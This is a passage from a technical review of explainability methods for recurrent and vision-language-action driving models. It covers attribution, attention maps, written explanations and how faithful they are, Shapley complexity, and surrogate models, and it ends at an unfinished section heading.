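To test attribution properly, researchers need a task where they know which inputs matter. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained LSTMs with one memory unit each to add or subtract two marked numbers in a sequence, using 50 networks for each task. A good attribution method should give nearly all the relevance to those two numbers, and in subtraction the second number should count negatively.

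Several methods passed the addition test. On subtraction, where the network has to retain the order of the numbers, only gradient times input and relevance propagation with the content-takes-all rule passed. Occlusion, which sets one input to zero and measures the change in the output, assigned the two numbers only about 25% of the total relevance. Arras and colleagues think this is because the training data had no sequences with one of the numbers missing. The same problem could easily arise in driving, because blanking a single frame removes the whole scene for a tenth of a second, and the network's response to that gap may have little to do with what the frame contained.

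The researchers then removed words from film reviews that an LSTM had classified by sentiment, starting with the words each method scored highest. On a scale where random removal scores 0 and removal guided by occlusion scores 100, relevance propagation scored 97 and gradient times input scored 66. This comparison favours occlusion, because occlusion scores words much as the test does. Still, gradient times input passed the arithmetic test but did noticeably worse on a real task, so success on a toy problem is weak evidence that a method will work on a car.

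Results were worse for long sequences of many measurements, which resemble driving data more than film reviews do. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that the gradient of an LSTM's output with respect to early inputs tends towards zero. For each step back in time, the gradient is multiplied by roughly

o_t · (1 - tanh²(c_t)) · f_t

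where o_t is the output gate. All three factors are normally below 1, so the product shrinks quickly. The middle factor is also close to zero when the memory cell holds a large value, which is what happened in the locked controller.

Ismail and colleagues tested this with sequences of 100 steps and 100 measurements per step, mostly random noise. When the informative part was in steps 30 to 70, an LSTM classified 98.6% of the sequences correctly, so it must have used that part. Yet the overlap between its gradient map and the informative part was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was also 0.000 when the informative part was in the first 30 steps, but there the LSTM was right only 53.4% of the time, so it had probably not learned to use those steps. A redesigned LSTM with direct access to earlier inputs scored 0.124, which is still low.

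In their experiment with brain scans, volunteers did a task and then rested, and an LSTM had to identify the task from the whole recording. The rest period contained no useful information, yet it supplied more than 70% of the inputs ranked in the top tenth by the LSTM's gradient map. Deleting those top-ranked inputs lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2 points, while deleting the top tenth from the redesigned network's map lowered it by 6. The LSTM had therefore relied on earlier inputs that its own gradient map ranked too low.

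Better methods than the plain gradient did not solve the problem. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) compared about ten methods, including integrated gradients and estimates of Shapley values, on networks that were at least 95% accurate. They replaced the highest-scoring inputs with fresh noise of the kind already in the data, so the networks never received unfamiliar input. For LSTMs, the drop in accuracy was not clearly different from the drop after replacing inputs at random.

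Across all the types of network tested, the methods were better at finding the right moment than the right measurement within it. If this holds for cars, a map might correctly pick out the frame from two seconds ago but fail to distinguish between the cyclist, the parked van and the traffic light in it. Scoring whole moments first, and then scoring individual measurements only within the high-scoring moments, improved the maps substantially. The maps for the transformers in the benchmark also had problems, so replacing a recurrent planner with a transformer does not guarantee a reliable map, even though it gives the gradient a more direct path to old frames.

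### What trajectory predictors leave out

Attribution has been more successful at answering the broader question of whether a driving model uses a category of input at all. Designers of trajectory predictors often credit good results to modelling how people react to one another. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) used Shapley values to test that claim in *You Mostly Walk Alone*. They avoided the problem of black or blank baselines by cutting the connection between a neighbour and the person or vehicle being predicted, as if the neighbour had never been there. For each scene they kept the score of the most influential neighbour.

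On three popular datasets, including the driving dataset nuScenes, that score was close to zero. A random road user pasted in from elsewhere scored about the same as the real neighbours. The predictors relied almost entirely on the past path of the road user whose movement they were predicting. Removing all neighbours left the average error of one predictor, Trajectron++, unchanged at 0.49 on nuScenes.

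The same kind of model did use information about neighbouring agents when those agents mattered more. On recordings of professional basketball, removing the other players and the ball raised Trajectron++'s average error from 4.86 to 6.62. In a version with stronger encoders, the same removal more than doubled the error at the end of the predicted path. The fault therefore seems to lie largely in the driving data, where most people keep going, rather than in the models' design.

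Trajectron++ and the stronger version encode each road user's history with an LSTM, so the nuScenes and basketball results apply directly to recurrent networks. The other two models tested, PECNet and Social-STGCNN, have no recurrent memory but showed the same pattern on the pedestrian data.

The method limits what the near-zero scores can show. Makansi and colleagues scored each input by how much it improved the forecast, so a neighbour that changed the forecast without improving it would get no credit. They also averaged over whole datasets, which can hide the few scenes in which someone swerves to avoid a cyclist. Even so, this is attribution at its most useful, because it contradicted what the designers had said about their own models and anyone with the models and the data can repeat the test.

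### Controllers that copy their own past actions

Although a predictor that extends a pedestrian's past path is often right, a controller that extends its own past actions can be dangerous on the road even if it performs just as well in tests.

Suppose a human driver brakes once a minute for two seconds, and a camera records ten frames a second. A controller that repeats the driver's previous action will be wrong in two of each minute's 600 frames, when the braking starts and when it ends, so it matches the driver 99.7% of the time. When the same controller drives by itself, it repeats its own previous action, so if it starts out not braking, it never brakes.

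De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), using the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the light can learn to brake when the light is on. If the light is covered during training, the network has to learn to brake based on the road, and it drives better even though it has less information.

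Waymo's team guarded against the same problem in ChauffeurNet. A planner that receives its own past motion might learn to stop at a stop sign only if it is already slowing down, and so never begin to slow. The team therefore hid the past motion in half of the training examples. Past motion is harder to hide from a network that works from camera images, because its hidden state can pick up the car's speed from the way the scene moves.

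When past actions are a separate input, attribution can expose a controller that copies them, because that input will dominate the scores. But some methods miss the copying. When the copying controller fails to brake at a stop sign, the plain gradient is 1 for its previous action and 0 for the sign, which reveals the fault. Gradient times input gives every input a score of zero, because the previous action was "no braking", which is encoded as 0.

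If the network infers its speed from the images, the attribution scores will fall on lane markings and kerbs, and the map will look like an attentive driver's. A high score for past motion also does not prove a fault, because on an open road the car should continue as before. It is more reliable to keep the history the same, insert a stop sign and check whether the car starts to brake.

### Exact Shapley values are hard to compute

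The Shapley formula scores each input using every subset of the other inputs. With 20 frames, that is about half a million subsets per frame. With 300 frames, or 30 seconds at ten frames a second, it is about 10^90.

There is probably no efficient way to compute exact Shapley values for all recurrent networks. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, proved that the task is NP-hard for recurrent networks with ReLU units, a common type that sets negative numbers to zero. This means that an efficient method for all such networks would also solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. The result holds even if the inputs are statistically independent, which should be an easy case.

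The proof starts from the fact that the Shapley values of a yes-or-no network add up to its output for this input minus the fraction of all possible inputs for which it outputs "yes". Anyone who could compute the values could therefore work out that fraction, and so find out whether any sequence of that length ever produces a "yes". For a car, an exact explanation of one decision based on, say, 50 frames would reveal whether any possible 50-frame history would make it brake, so it's not surprising that computing one is hard. Marzouk and colleagues proved a similar result for the simplest version of Shapley values, which compares the input with a single baseline.

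Exact values take polynomial time to compute for some simpler models, such as weighted automata, which process a sequence with a fixed table of numbers for each symbol. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk and Bassan (2025) extended an efficient method to linear recurrent networks, which have no squashing function. This covers the toy controller's memory, but not an LSTM or a state-space model whose update depends on the input, such as Mamba.

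These results concern the worst case and exact values. Engineers use estimates based on a sample of subsets, and the hardness proofs do not settle how accurate such estimates can be. Checking them has been difficult because the true values were available only for very small networks. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) partly address this in *Verified SHAP*. Their algorithm divides the subsets into groups, computes guaranteed limits on an input's effect within each group, and keeps splitting groups until the limits are close enough. If the lower limit for a phantom vehicle's share in the braking is above zero, the share is certainly positive. The algorithm can still take exponential time, and they tested it on tabular data and images rather than on recurrent networks.

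### When the same scores fit opposite behaviour

Even exact attribution scores may not show how a network would behave if its input changed. Consider two controllers that set the braking force from the distance to the car ahead. Both apply no force at 100 metres and half force at 20 metres. As the distance shrinks below 20 metres, one brakes harder and follows safely, while the other eases off and will hit the car in front. With 100 metres as the baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values give the distance a score of one half at 20 metres in both controllers, because with a single input, completeness fixes the score from the outputs at those two distances alone.

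Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version. It applies to any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own effect. Someone who uses only the scores to decide between two hypotheses about a model's behaviour near an input, such as "more braking" and "less braking", cannot be guaranteed to do better than guessing. The guaranteed sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

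The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside that range. It also assumes that the model could be any member of a family rich enough to combine a given behaviour near the input with straight-line behaviour further away. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. The toy controller does not, because its memory can only add up fixed shares, which is why its scores were so easy to interpret. A large recurrent network that processes a fixed number of frames is a function of those frames, so the theorem should apply if the network is flexible enough.

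The theorem does not show that the scores are wrong for any particular network, and training might produce networks for which they are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on feed-forward networks with tables of data and convolutional networks with images, but not on recurrent networks. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing on both kinds of data. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did better on the tables but not on the images. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient when the question is about a very small change, which is what the gradient measures. But an investigator usually wants to know about a larger change, such as what would have happened without the lorry.

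*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are strongly correlated. This is because equally good models can rely on different inputs from a correlated group. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so one network may depend mainly on the tenth frame and its retrained successor on the eleventh, although both drive equally well. A changed heat map after a software update is therefore poor evidence that the car's behaviour has changed. This matters less to a crash investigator, who has to explain only the version that was in the car.

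Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach: decide exactly what one wants to know, then run the model many times with the relevant input changed. For a recurrent network, the engineer also has to restore the hidden state from before the input first appeared, because deleting a phantom vehicle from the current frame alone doesn't remove whatever the hidden state has already stored about it.

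### Attribution and the four tests

Suppose a company explains the phantom braking on the motorway with a heat map, in which the brightest spot is the shadow of a bridge 0.8 seconds before the car braked. To test whether the map is faithful, someone has to remove the shadow from the recording, replay the drive from an earlier hidden state and check whether the car still brakes. Engineers can understand the map if they know the method and the baseline. A jury could easily take the bright spot to mean that the network registered the shadow as a vehicle, which the map does not show.

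The map can be checked by removing the shadow and seeing whether the braking changes, but outsiders need the network and the recording to do this. The map fails the fourth test completely because a bright spot looks the same on a real pedestrian as on a reflection, and doesn't connect the braking to a standard of good driving in either case.

The map can still save the engineer a lot of work. Three seconds of video at ten frames a second contain 30 moments, and attribution might narrow these to ten. Removing each of the ten separately takes ten replays. Because either of two sightings can be enough to make the car brake, the engineer should also remove the moments in pairs, which takes another 45 replays.

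## Do attention maps and written explanations report the model's own reasons?

Replaying a drive dozens of times is practical after a crash, but a passenger or safety driver needs an explanation while the car is moving. Some designers have therefore built driving networks that produce explanations as they drive. An explanation may be an attention map, which highlights the parts of the image the network weighted most heavily, or a sentence such as "slowing down because the light is red". Both are easy to understand, but it is much harder to check whether they are faithful to how the network made its decision.

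### A steering controller with an attention map

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built a recurrent steering controller whose attention map is part of the computation. Image-processing layers divide each camera frame into a grid of regions and describe every region i with a list of numbers x_i. The network then gives each region a weight α_i and passes the weighted sum to an LSTM:

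y_t = Σ_i α_(t,i) x_(t,i), where the weights α_(t,i) add up to 1

The LSTM updates its hidden state from y_t, and the network computes the steering from the updated state. The attention weights depend on the previous hidden state as well as the current frame, so the network's memory affects which regions it weights. Adding attention did not reduce steering accuracy on three datasets totaling about 16 hours of driving.

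A region with a high attention weight doesn't necessarily affect the steering. Suppose one region has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. The first adds nothing to the weighted sum and the second adds 0.5, but the first looks nine times as important on the map.

Kim and Canny tested the attention map by grouping its highlighted pixels into blobs, masking one blob at a time and having the network compute the steering again. If the steering hardly changed, they removed the blob from the map. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) reports that this filtering eliminated about 60% of the highlighted pixels, so most of what a viewer would have taken for the reason behind the steering had no noticeable effect on it.

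The blobs that remain after filtering did affect the steering, so the filtered map is better evidence of the model's reasons than the raw one, but it can still leave out causes. If either of two lane markings is enough to keep the car on course, masking one blob at a time misses both. Masking also can't reveal the effect of information the LSTM has retained about a pedestrian who was visible several seconds ago but is no longer in the image.

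### Sentences tied to the controller's attention

Kim and colleagues wanted to train a controller that could also explain its actions in words, so they collected the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation (BDD-X) dataset, which has 6,984 annotated dashcam videos and about 77 hours of driving. They asked online workers who knew US traffic rules to imagine they were driving instructors. For each of more than 26,000 actions, a worker wrote what the driver was doing and why, for example that the car was moving left because a school bus ahead was stopping.

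These annotations are an observer's reasons, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The workers hadn't driven the cars, and nobody had access to the network's own reasons. This limits what a network can learn from the dataset. A sensible instructor would write "because the light is red" but rarely "because of the shadow of a bridge". If a controller brakes for a shadow, a text generator trained on such sentences will probably give a reason that sounds more sensible.

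The controller combined attention with an LSTM and predicted the car's acceleration and change of course. Kim and colleagues trained it first, froze it, and then trained a second LSTM to generate the sentences. They compared three versions of this generator:

- The strongly aligned generator works from the image features as the controller's attention has weighted them.
- The weakly aligned generator has its own attention map, but training penalises it for differing from the controller's map.
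- The rationalising generator has its own map and no such penalty.

All three also receive the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course. The table shows how closely the explanations matched the annotators' wording, measured by CIDEr-D, a standard captioning score. It also shows the number of explanations, out of 250, that at least two of three human judges rated correct.

| Generator | Match with annotators' wording | Rated correct by judges |
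|---|---|---|
| Rationalising | 62.0 | 64.0% |
| Strongly aligned | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| Weakly aligned | 69.5 | 66.0% |

Alignment improved the match with human wording, but the judges' ratings are less encouraging. The gap between 64% and 66% is five explanations out of 250, which could easily be chance. More importantly, sentences can score well on both measures by seeming right to people who look at the scene, whether or not they identify what the controller used.

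Kim and colleagues give an example where alignment seems to help. The controller's attention map covered a vehicle in front, and the aligned generators produced "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the rationalising generator gave a right turn as the reason for slowing. But nobody removed the vehicle to test whether the controller would still slow down. The generators were also aligned with the raw attention map, because Kim and colleagues left filtering for future work. An aligned sentence may therefore describe one of the many highlighted regions that have no effect on the controller's output.

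### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, language-processing researchers began debating whether attention weights explain a network's output. Most of their evidence comes from recurrent networks. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the debate mostly features simple text classifiers built on a BiLSTM, a pair of LSTMs in which one reads the text forwards and the other backwards. Such a classifier gives an attention weight to the hidden state at each word and uses the weighted sum of these states to classify the text.

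Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient scores for the same words. They also found very different sets of weights that led to equivalent predictions. If a classifier labels a film review negative whether the weight falls on "dreadful" or on "the", the weight on "dreadful" doesn't explain the label. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights in trained classifiers and observed the output. Altering higher weights tended to have larger effects, but gradients often predicted the effects better.

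Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that such results don't rule out attention as an explanation. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes two of their tests. In the first, they set all the attention weights to the same value, and on some datasets the classifier did about as well as before. Attention was unnecessary for those tasks, so scrambling it there reveals little about tasks that need it. In the second, they transferred an LSTM's learned attention weights to a simpler network without memory, which then did significantly better than when it learned its own weights. The LSTM's weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. However, Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained networks with alternative weights, which *The elephant in the interpretability room* takes as a sign that attention is not always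 faithful.

Part of the case against attention is that it disagrees with gradients, which may themselves be wrong. Ismail and colleagues showed that an LSTM's gradient can vanish for inputs that the network clearly used. The experiments that altered the attention weights directly don't have this weakness, so they are stronger evidence.

Recurrence probably causes some of the problem. After a BiLSTM processes "a dreadful film", its hidden state at "film" also contains information about "dreadful", so a high weight on one word may reflect its neighbour. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, proposed an additional training objective for individual words, and their results suggest that attention can then faithfully explain a recurrent network.

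Kim and Canny's controller largely avoids this mixing because it weights regions of the current frame before the LSTM combines them with older information. A bright spot on its map therefore corresponds to that part of the frame. But the map assigns no weights to earlier frames. A controller that weighted its earlier hidden states would show which moments it drew on, although each state would already blend in everything before it.

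### Models that generate the text first

Vision-language-action models generate the text before the path, so the text can in principle help determine where the car goes. Researchers have tested written explanations most thoroughly in these models, but the models are transformers, so the results don't automatically apply to recurrent controllers.

The models differ in how they connect the text to the planned path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo generates one sentence that gives a decision and its cause, and a separate path generator then uses the language model's internal values for both the images and the sentence. Alpamayo-1.5 was trained further with rewards, partly to make its text and path agree. AutoVLA produces its text and path as one continuous sequence. ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene and condenses the result into a single list of numbers for its planner. *Beyond Textual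 Chain-of-Thought (2026)* describes other designs, in which the text and the path both come from the same visual features and the path doesn't depend on the text. Designers have a practical reason to keep the path independent of the text, because generating long passages is too slow for real-time driving.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether written reasoning improves planning by training models with different inputs on about 50,000 driving samples. Removing the reasoning barely changed the planning scores, but removing the car's own motion and its navigation instructions lowered them sharply. A model given neither images nor reasoning did at least as well as the full model. This resembles the behavior of the recurrent controllers that copy their own past actions.

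However, these models were trained separately, so the comparison shows only that a model can learn to plan well without written reasoning. A model that has such reasoning might still use it.

### Editing the stated reason

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this directly in October 2026 by editing the text of four trained models. They let each model generate its explanation, replaced the explanation with an altered version and computed the path again. Any change of wording might disturb a network, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

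Δ = D(path with edited text, original path) - D(path with paraphrase, original path)

Here D is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths. In one edit, Manalu and colleagues rewrote the decision, for instance by changing a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right. In others, they negated the decision or replaced it with one from another scene. They also deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. For comparison, they blanked the model's cameras. The table gives average changes in metres on two sets of real driving scenes.

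| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | -0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected ORION and AutoVLA more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, reversing the decision stated in the text had no more effect than paraphrasing it. A passenger who took ORION's text as the reason for its path would be mistaken, even if the text described the path correctly.

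Changing the sentence's meaning did affect the path Alpamayo-1.5 planned. Rewriting the decision had the largest effect, about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, and the other two changes had effects of 14% and 18%. But deleting the sentence moved the path hardly any further than paraphrasing it did. A false sentence can change the path, but without any sentence Alpamayo-1.5 would usually have planned much the same path from the images and the vehicle's recent motion.

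The 19% figure does not measure the share of the decision that comes from the text, because blanking the cameras is drastic, while some of the text edits require only a small change in the path. If an edit replaced a move of half a metre to the left with one of half a metre to the right, a model that followed its text perfectly would shift its path by a metre at most. Comparing the measured change with the change that the edited sentence required would be more informative.

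Other experiments with Alpamayo-1.5 gave conflicting results. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted text into the model while it drove in the CARLA simulator. On an empty road, the car travelled 20 metres less in about six seconds when the text described a car ahead. When a pedestrian stood near the kerb and the inserted text described a clear road, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped when the model used its own text. The same false text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper limit, because Alpamayo was trained on real images and probably handles simulated ones less well.

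By contrast, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found that inserted text had no effect on Alpamayo-1.5's path. They tested five texts, including one about a red light and emergency braking, in one real scene where the car was accelerating through a green light. The path stayed the same even when they hid the images and the car's past motion, which left the text as the only guide. They conclude that the path generator never uses the text. The inserted text may instead have failed to reach the path generator, since the other two teams did find an effect. Manalu and colleagues' intermediate result deserves the most weight, because it comes from 349 real driving events of the kind that Alpamayo's developers designed it for.

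Nguyen and colleagues confirmed the finding about ORION in the simulator that supplied its training data. ORION's text and actions agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. But a text that made the car plan a shorter path had almost the same effect when they shuffled its words into nonsense, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. The text and the path agree because both depend on the same images.

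### Removing the object that the text mentions

In a second experiment, Manalu and colleagues changed the scene instead of the text. They took the object named as the reason in a model's sentence, erased it from every camera frame with image-editing software, and let the model generate a new sentence and path. They did this with the two Alpamayo models and AutoVLA.

None of the new sentences implied that the erased object was still present, so the text depends on what is in the images. But the path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original sentence gave a stopped truck as the reason for nudging right. With the truck erased, the new sentence gave another vehicle as the reason for nudging left, but the path stayed nearly the same. Manalu and colleagues only give examples of such mismatches, so it's unclear how common they are.

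### Left, right and the bend in the road

Manalu and colleagues selected the unedited scenes in which a model's text described a movement to the left or right, and checked whether the path ended on that side. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its text in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly less often than chance. AutoVLA's path matched in 66 of 74 scenes on the same dataset and in 187 of 202 on the other.

Road curvature could explain many of the mismatches found for Alpamayo, so the result may be less damning than it looks. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 64 metres during Alpamayo's 6.4-second path. On a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres, staying in the lane moves the car about 4 metres to one side over that distance, while a nudge around a parked vehicle may move it only a metre or so. If the road bends right, a car that nudges left will still end up to the right of its original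 heading.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, found such a case. Alpamayo-1.5's text described a nudge to the left around a rubbish bin, and its path ended 6.58 metres to the right. But relative to the lane, the car had moved from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it, as the text described. Yu and colleagues also asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to judge whether texts and paths matched. It wrongly flagged 15 of 74 matching pairs when it had only the raw coordinates, and 4 when it also had the car's position in the lane.

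Curvature probably affects AutoVLA's result less than Alpamayo-1.5's. The typical endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's left and right paths were only a centimetre apart. AutoVLA's were about 7 metres apart on DriveLM, which suggests lane changes and turns, and a gentle bend is less likely to hide those.

Human labels give a better estimate of Alpamayo-1.5's mismatches. Yu and colleagues examined 150 of its texts and rejected 50 as unreliable, mostly because they described things the images didn't support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. The path carried out the described manoeuvre in 74 of the remaining 100 cases. These cases included stopping and following as well as moving sideways, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 71 out of 155. But mismatches remain when people take the road into account, and 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the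 74 that matched.

### Useful, consistent and faithful reasoning

A written explanation may match the path without having produced it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at its action. In July 2026 they looked for a link between the two in Alpamayo. For 200 scenes, an annotator compared the texts the model wrote before and after reward-based training. The training often made the path more accurate even when the text had not changed or had become worse. Better driving is therefore poor evidence of better reasons, although the two are not wholly unrelated, since sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the annotator preferred the new text.

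Foutter and colleagues then defined faithfulness more precisely. They describe a chain that runs from the images to a scene description, a justification, a decision and finally a path. In a faithful model, each step affects the path only through the steps after it. If someone overwrites the decision "keep lane" with "turn right", the path must turn right, and the model cannot use the images to revert to the original path.

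Since this is hard to test during training, they check five pairs for consistency instead:

1. the images and the scene description
2. the scene description and the justification
3. the justification and the decision
4. the decision and the path
5. the justification and the path

A faithful model provably passes all five consistency checks if the checks themselves are perfect. Each step comes from the one before, so it must fit that step. The path must also fit the justification, because it can depend on the justification only through the decision. But an unfaithful model can pass every check too. It can compute its path straight from the images and separately generate a text that fits both, so that changing the text would not change the path.

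The proof assumes that each step of a faithful model follows sensibly from the last. This assumption matters in cases like the phantom braking on the motorway. Suppose a model generates "stopped vehicle ahead" when the lane is empty, then brakes because of that text. The text fails the first check because the images show no vehicle, but it correctly identifies why the car braked. A company that discarded every inconsistent text would therefore lose some of those most useful to a crash investigator.

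Training for consistency partly works. Foutter and colleagues trained a separate model, Pinocchio, to recognise inconsistent pairs, and rewarded a driving model for avoiding them. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4% of the driving model's outputs passed all the checks, compared with 43.4% for a version rewarded only for accurate paths and 57.5% for one rewarded for reasoning like an expert's. Its average path error was slightly higher than that of the version rewarded for accuracy, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17. Google's Gemini model judged the results and had also labelled Pinocchio's training examples, so the driving model may partly have learned what Gemini accepts. However, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of a sample, depending on the check.

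They also added fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 images to test whether consistent reasoning helps in an emergency. Their model responded correctly in both text and path, for matching reasons, in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The difference is about five scenes versus three, too few to show a real difference between the models.

### A text generator attached to a recurrent controller

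Kim and colleagues froze their recurrent controller before the generator produced its first sentence, so it is an extreme case of a model whose text cannot affect its driving. The sentences could still be trustworthy, as a speedometer is. It has no effect on a car's speed, but people trust it because its reading changes when the speed changes. A sentence generator would deserve similar trust if its output changed with whatever influenced the controller's decisions.

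Manalu and colleagues' object-removal experiment can be adapted to test this. Suppose the car brakes and the reason in the written explanation is a pedestrian. An engineer erases the pedestrian from every frame, restores the hidden state from before the pedestrian appeared and replays the drive. There are four possible outcomes.

| | New sentence omits the pedestrian | New sentence still mentions the pedestrian |
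|---|---|---|
| Braking stops | The sentence followed the cause | The sentence depends on something else in the scene |
| Braking continues | The pedestrian was not needed for the braking | Neither the braking nor the sentence needed the pedestrian |

Removing the pedestrian supports the written explanation only if the braking stops. If the braking continues, the engineer should also remove the pedestrian together with other possible causes, in case any one of them was enough to cause the braking.

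The role of memory has to be tested separately, because Kim and colleagues' generator receives the weighted image features and the controller's commands but not the controller's hidden state. If the car brakes on an empty road because of a remembered pedestrian, as the toy controller does, a generator that receives only recent frames and the command to brake has no information about the real reason. After training on BDD-X, it will probably produce a reason that an instructor would find sensible. The engineer can check for this by keeping the current frame fixed and swapping one hidden state for another. If the car brakes with only one of them, a faithful generator must attribute the braking to the remembered pedestrian.

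Giving the generator access to the hidden state would make such an answer possible, but the generator would still need suitable sentences to learn from. To produce them, engineers could remove an object or an earlier frame, check whether the braking stops, and train the generator only on reasons that pass this test. They could also make the controller act on the generated sentence, so that the sentence becomes a real cause of the decision. Nguyen and colleagues' simulated pedestrian shows why this is dangerous: a false sentence about a clear road could then cause a crash. Concept layers, which a later section covers, use a more limited set of human terms as a step in reaching the decision.

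Even if nobody has tested a recurrent controller's explanation generator in this way, a sentence it shows on the dashboard can help a passenger who can look out of the window and see the cyclist, but a crash investigator should treat that sentence as a hypothesis to test by replay.

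## Can a simpler surrogate model stand in for the network?

Engineers can train a surrogate model to imitate the network in a form that people can read, such as a short formula or a decision tree. They can run it to predict what the car would do in a different situation, which they can't do with an explanatory sentence on a dashboard. Studying the surrogate instead of the network is safe only if what they learn about the surrogate is also true of the network.

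### A formula for one decision

A local surrogate imitates the network only in the neighbourhood of a single case. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work with any model. For a camera image, it has five steps:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random set of patches greyed out.
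3. Run the network on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that depends on how closely it resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which patches are still visible, using only a few patches.

The fit makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) [f(z) - g(z')]², with π(z) = exp(-D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the network's output for the altered image z, and g is the linear formula. The list z' has a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each grey one. D is the distance between z and the original image x, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A patch with a large positive coefficient raised the output.

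Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple product-review classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, so the researchers knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of them. It can also report how well its formula fits the altered copies, so users can tell when a linear formula is too simple.

For a network with memory, however, the formula can fit perfectly and still leave out the cause. At frame 4, the toy controller brakes on an empty road because of a pedestrian in frame 1. If LIME greys out patches of frame 4 but leaves the memory unchanged, the controller brakes for every altered copy. The best formula is then a constant, with a coefficient of zero for every patch and zero error. To identify the pedestrian as the cause, LIME has to grey out earlier frames too and replay the drive from before the pedestrian appeared.

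The type of surrogate also affects how closely it matches the model. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compared local surrogates on a table of diabetes data, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match. A linear surrogate scored 0.886 and an ordinary decision tree 0.562. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation introduces uncertainty, so a single run is weak evidence.

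### A tree for the whole network

A global surrogate imitates the network across all its inputs. Engineers often use a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the gap ahead under 20 metres?" Each path ends at a leaf that gives the action. To build a tree, a process they call distillation, engineers record the network's inputs and outputs while it drives. An algorithm then grows the tree one question at a time, choosing the question that best separates the network's different outputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites an early example, TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1995.

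A tree trained only on the network's own drives can fail when the tree itself is driving. It drifts slightly off course, reaches a position the network was never in, and has no example of how to recover. The DAgger algorithm fixes this by letting the tree drive, recording what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached, and retraining the tree on the enlarged set. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distils its trees this way.

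VIPER, which *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced, also gives more weight to situations where a mistake is costly. According to *MAVIPER* (2022), the weight of a situation s is

V(s) - min_a Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the score the network can expect from there and min_a Q(s, a) is the score it can expect after taking the worst available action. An empty road gets a low weight because a brief mistake there costs little, while a pedestrian in the lane gets a high one.

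### How a rule can match 99.7% of frames and miss most of the braking

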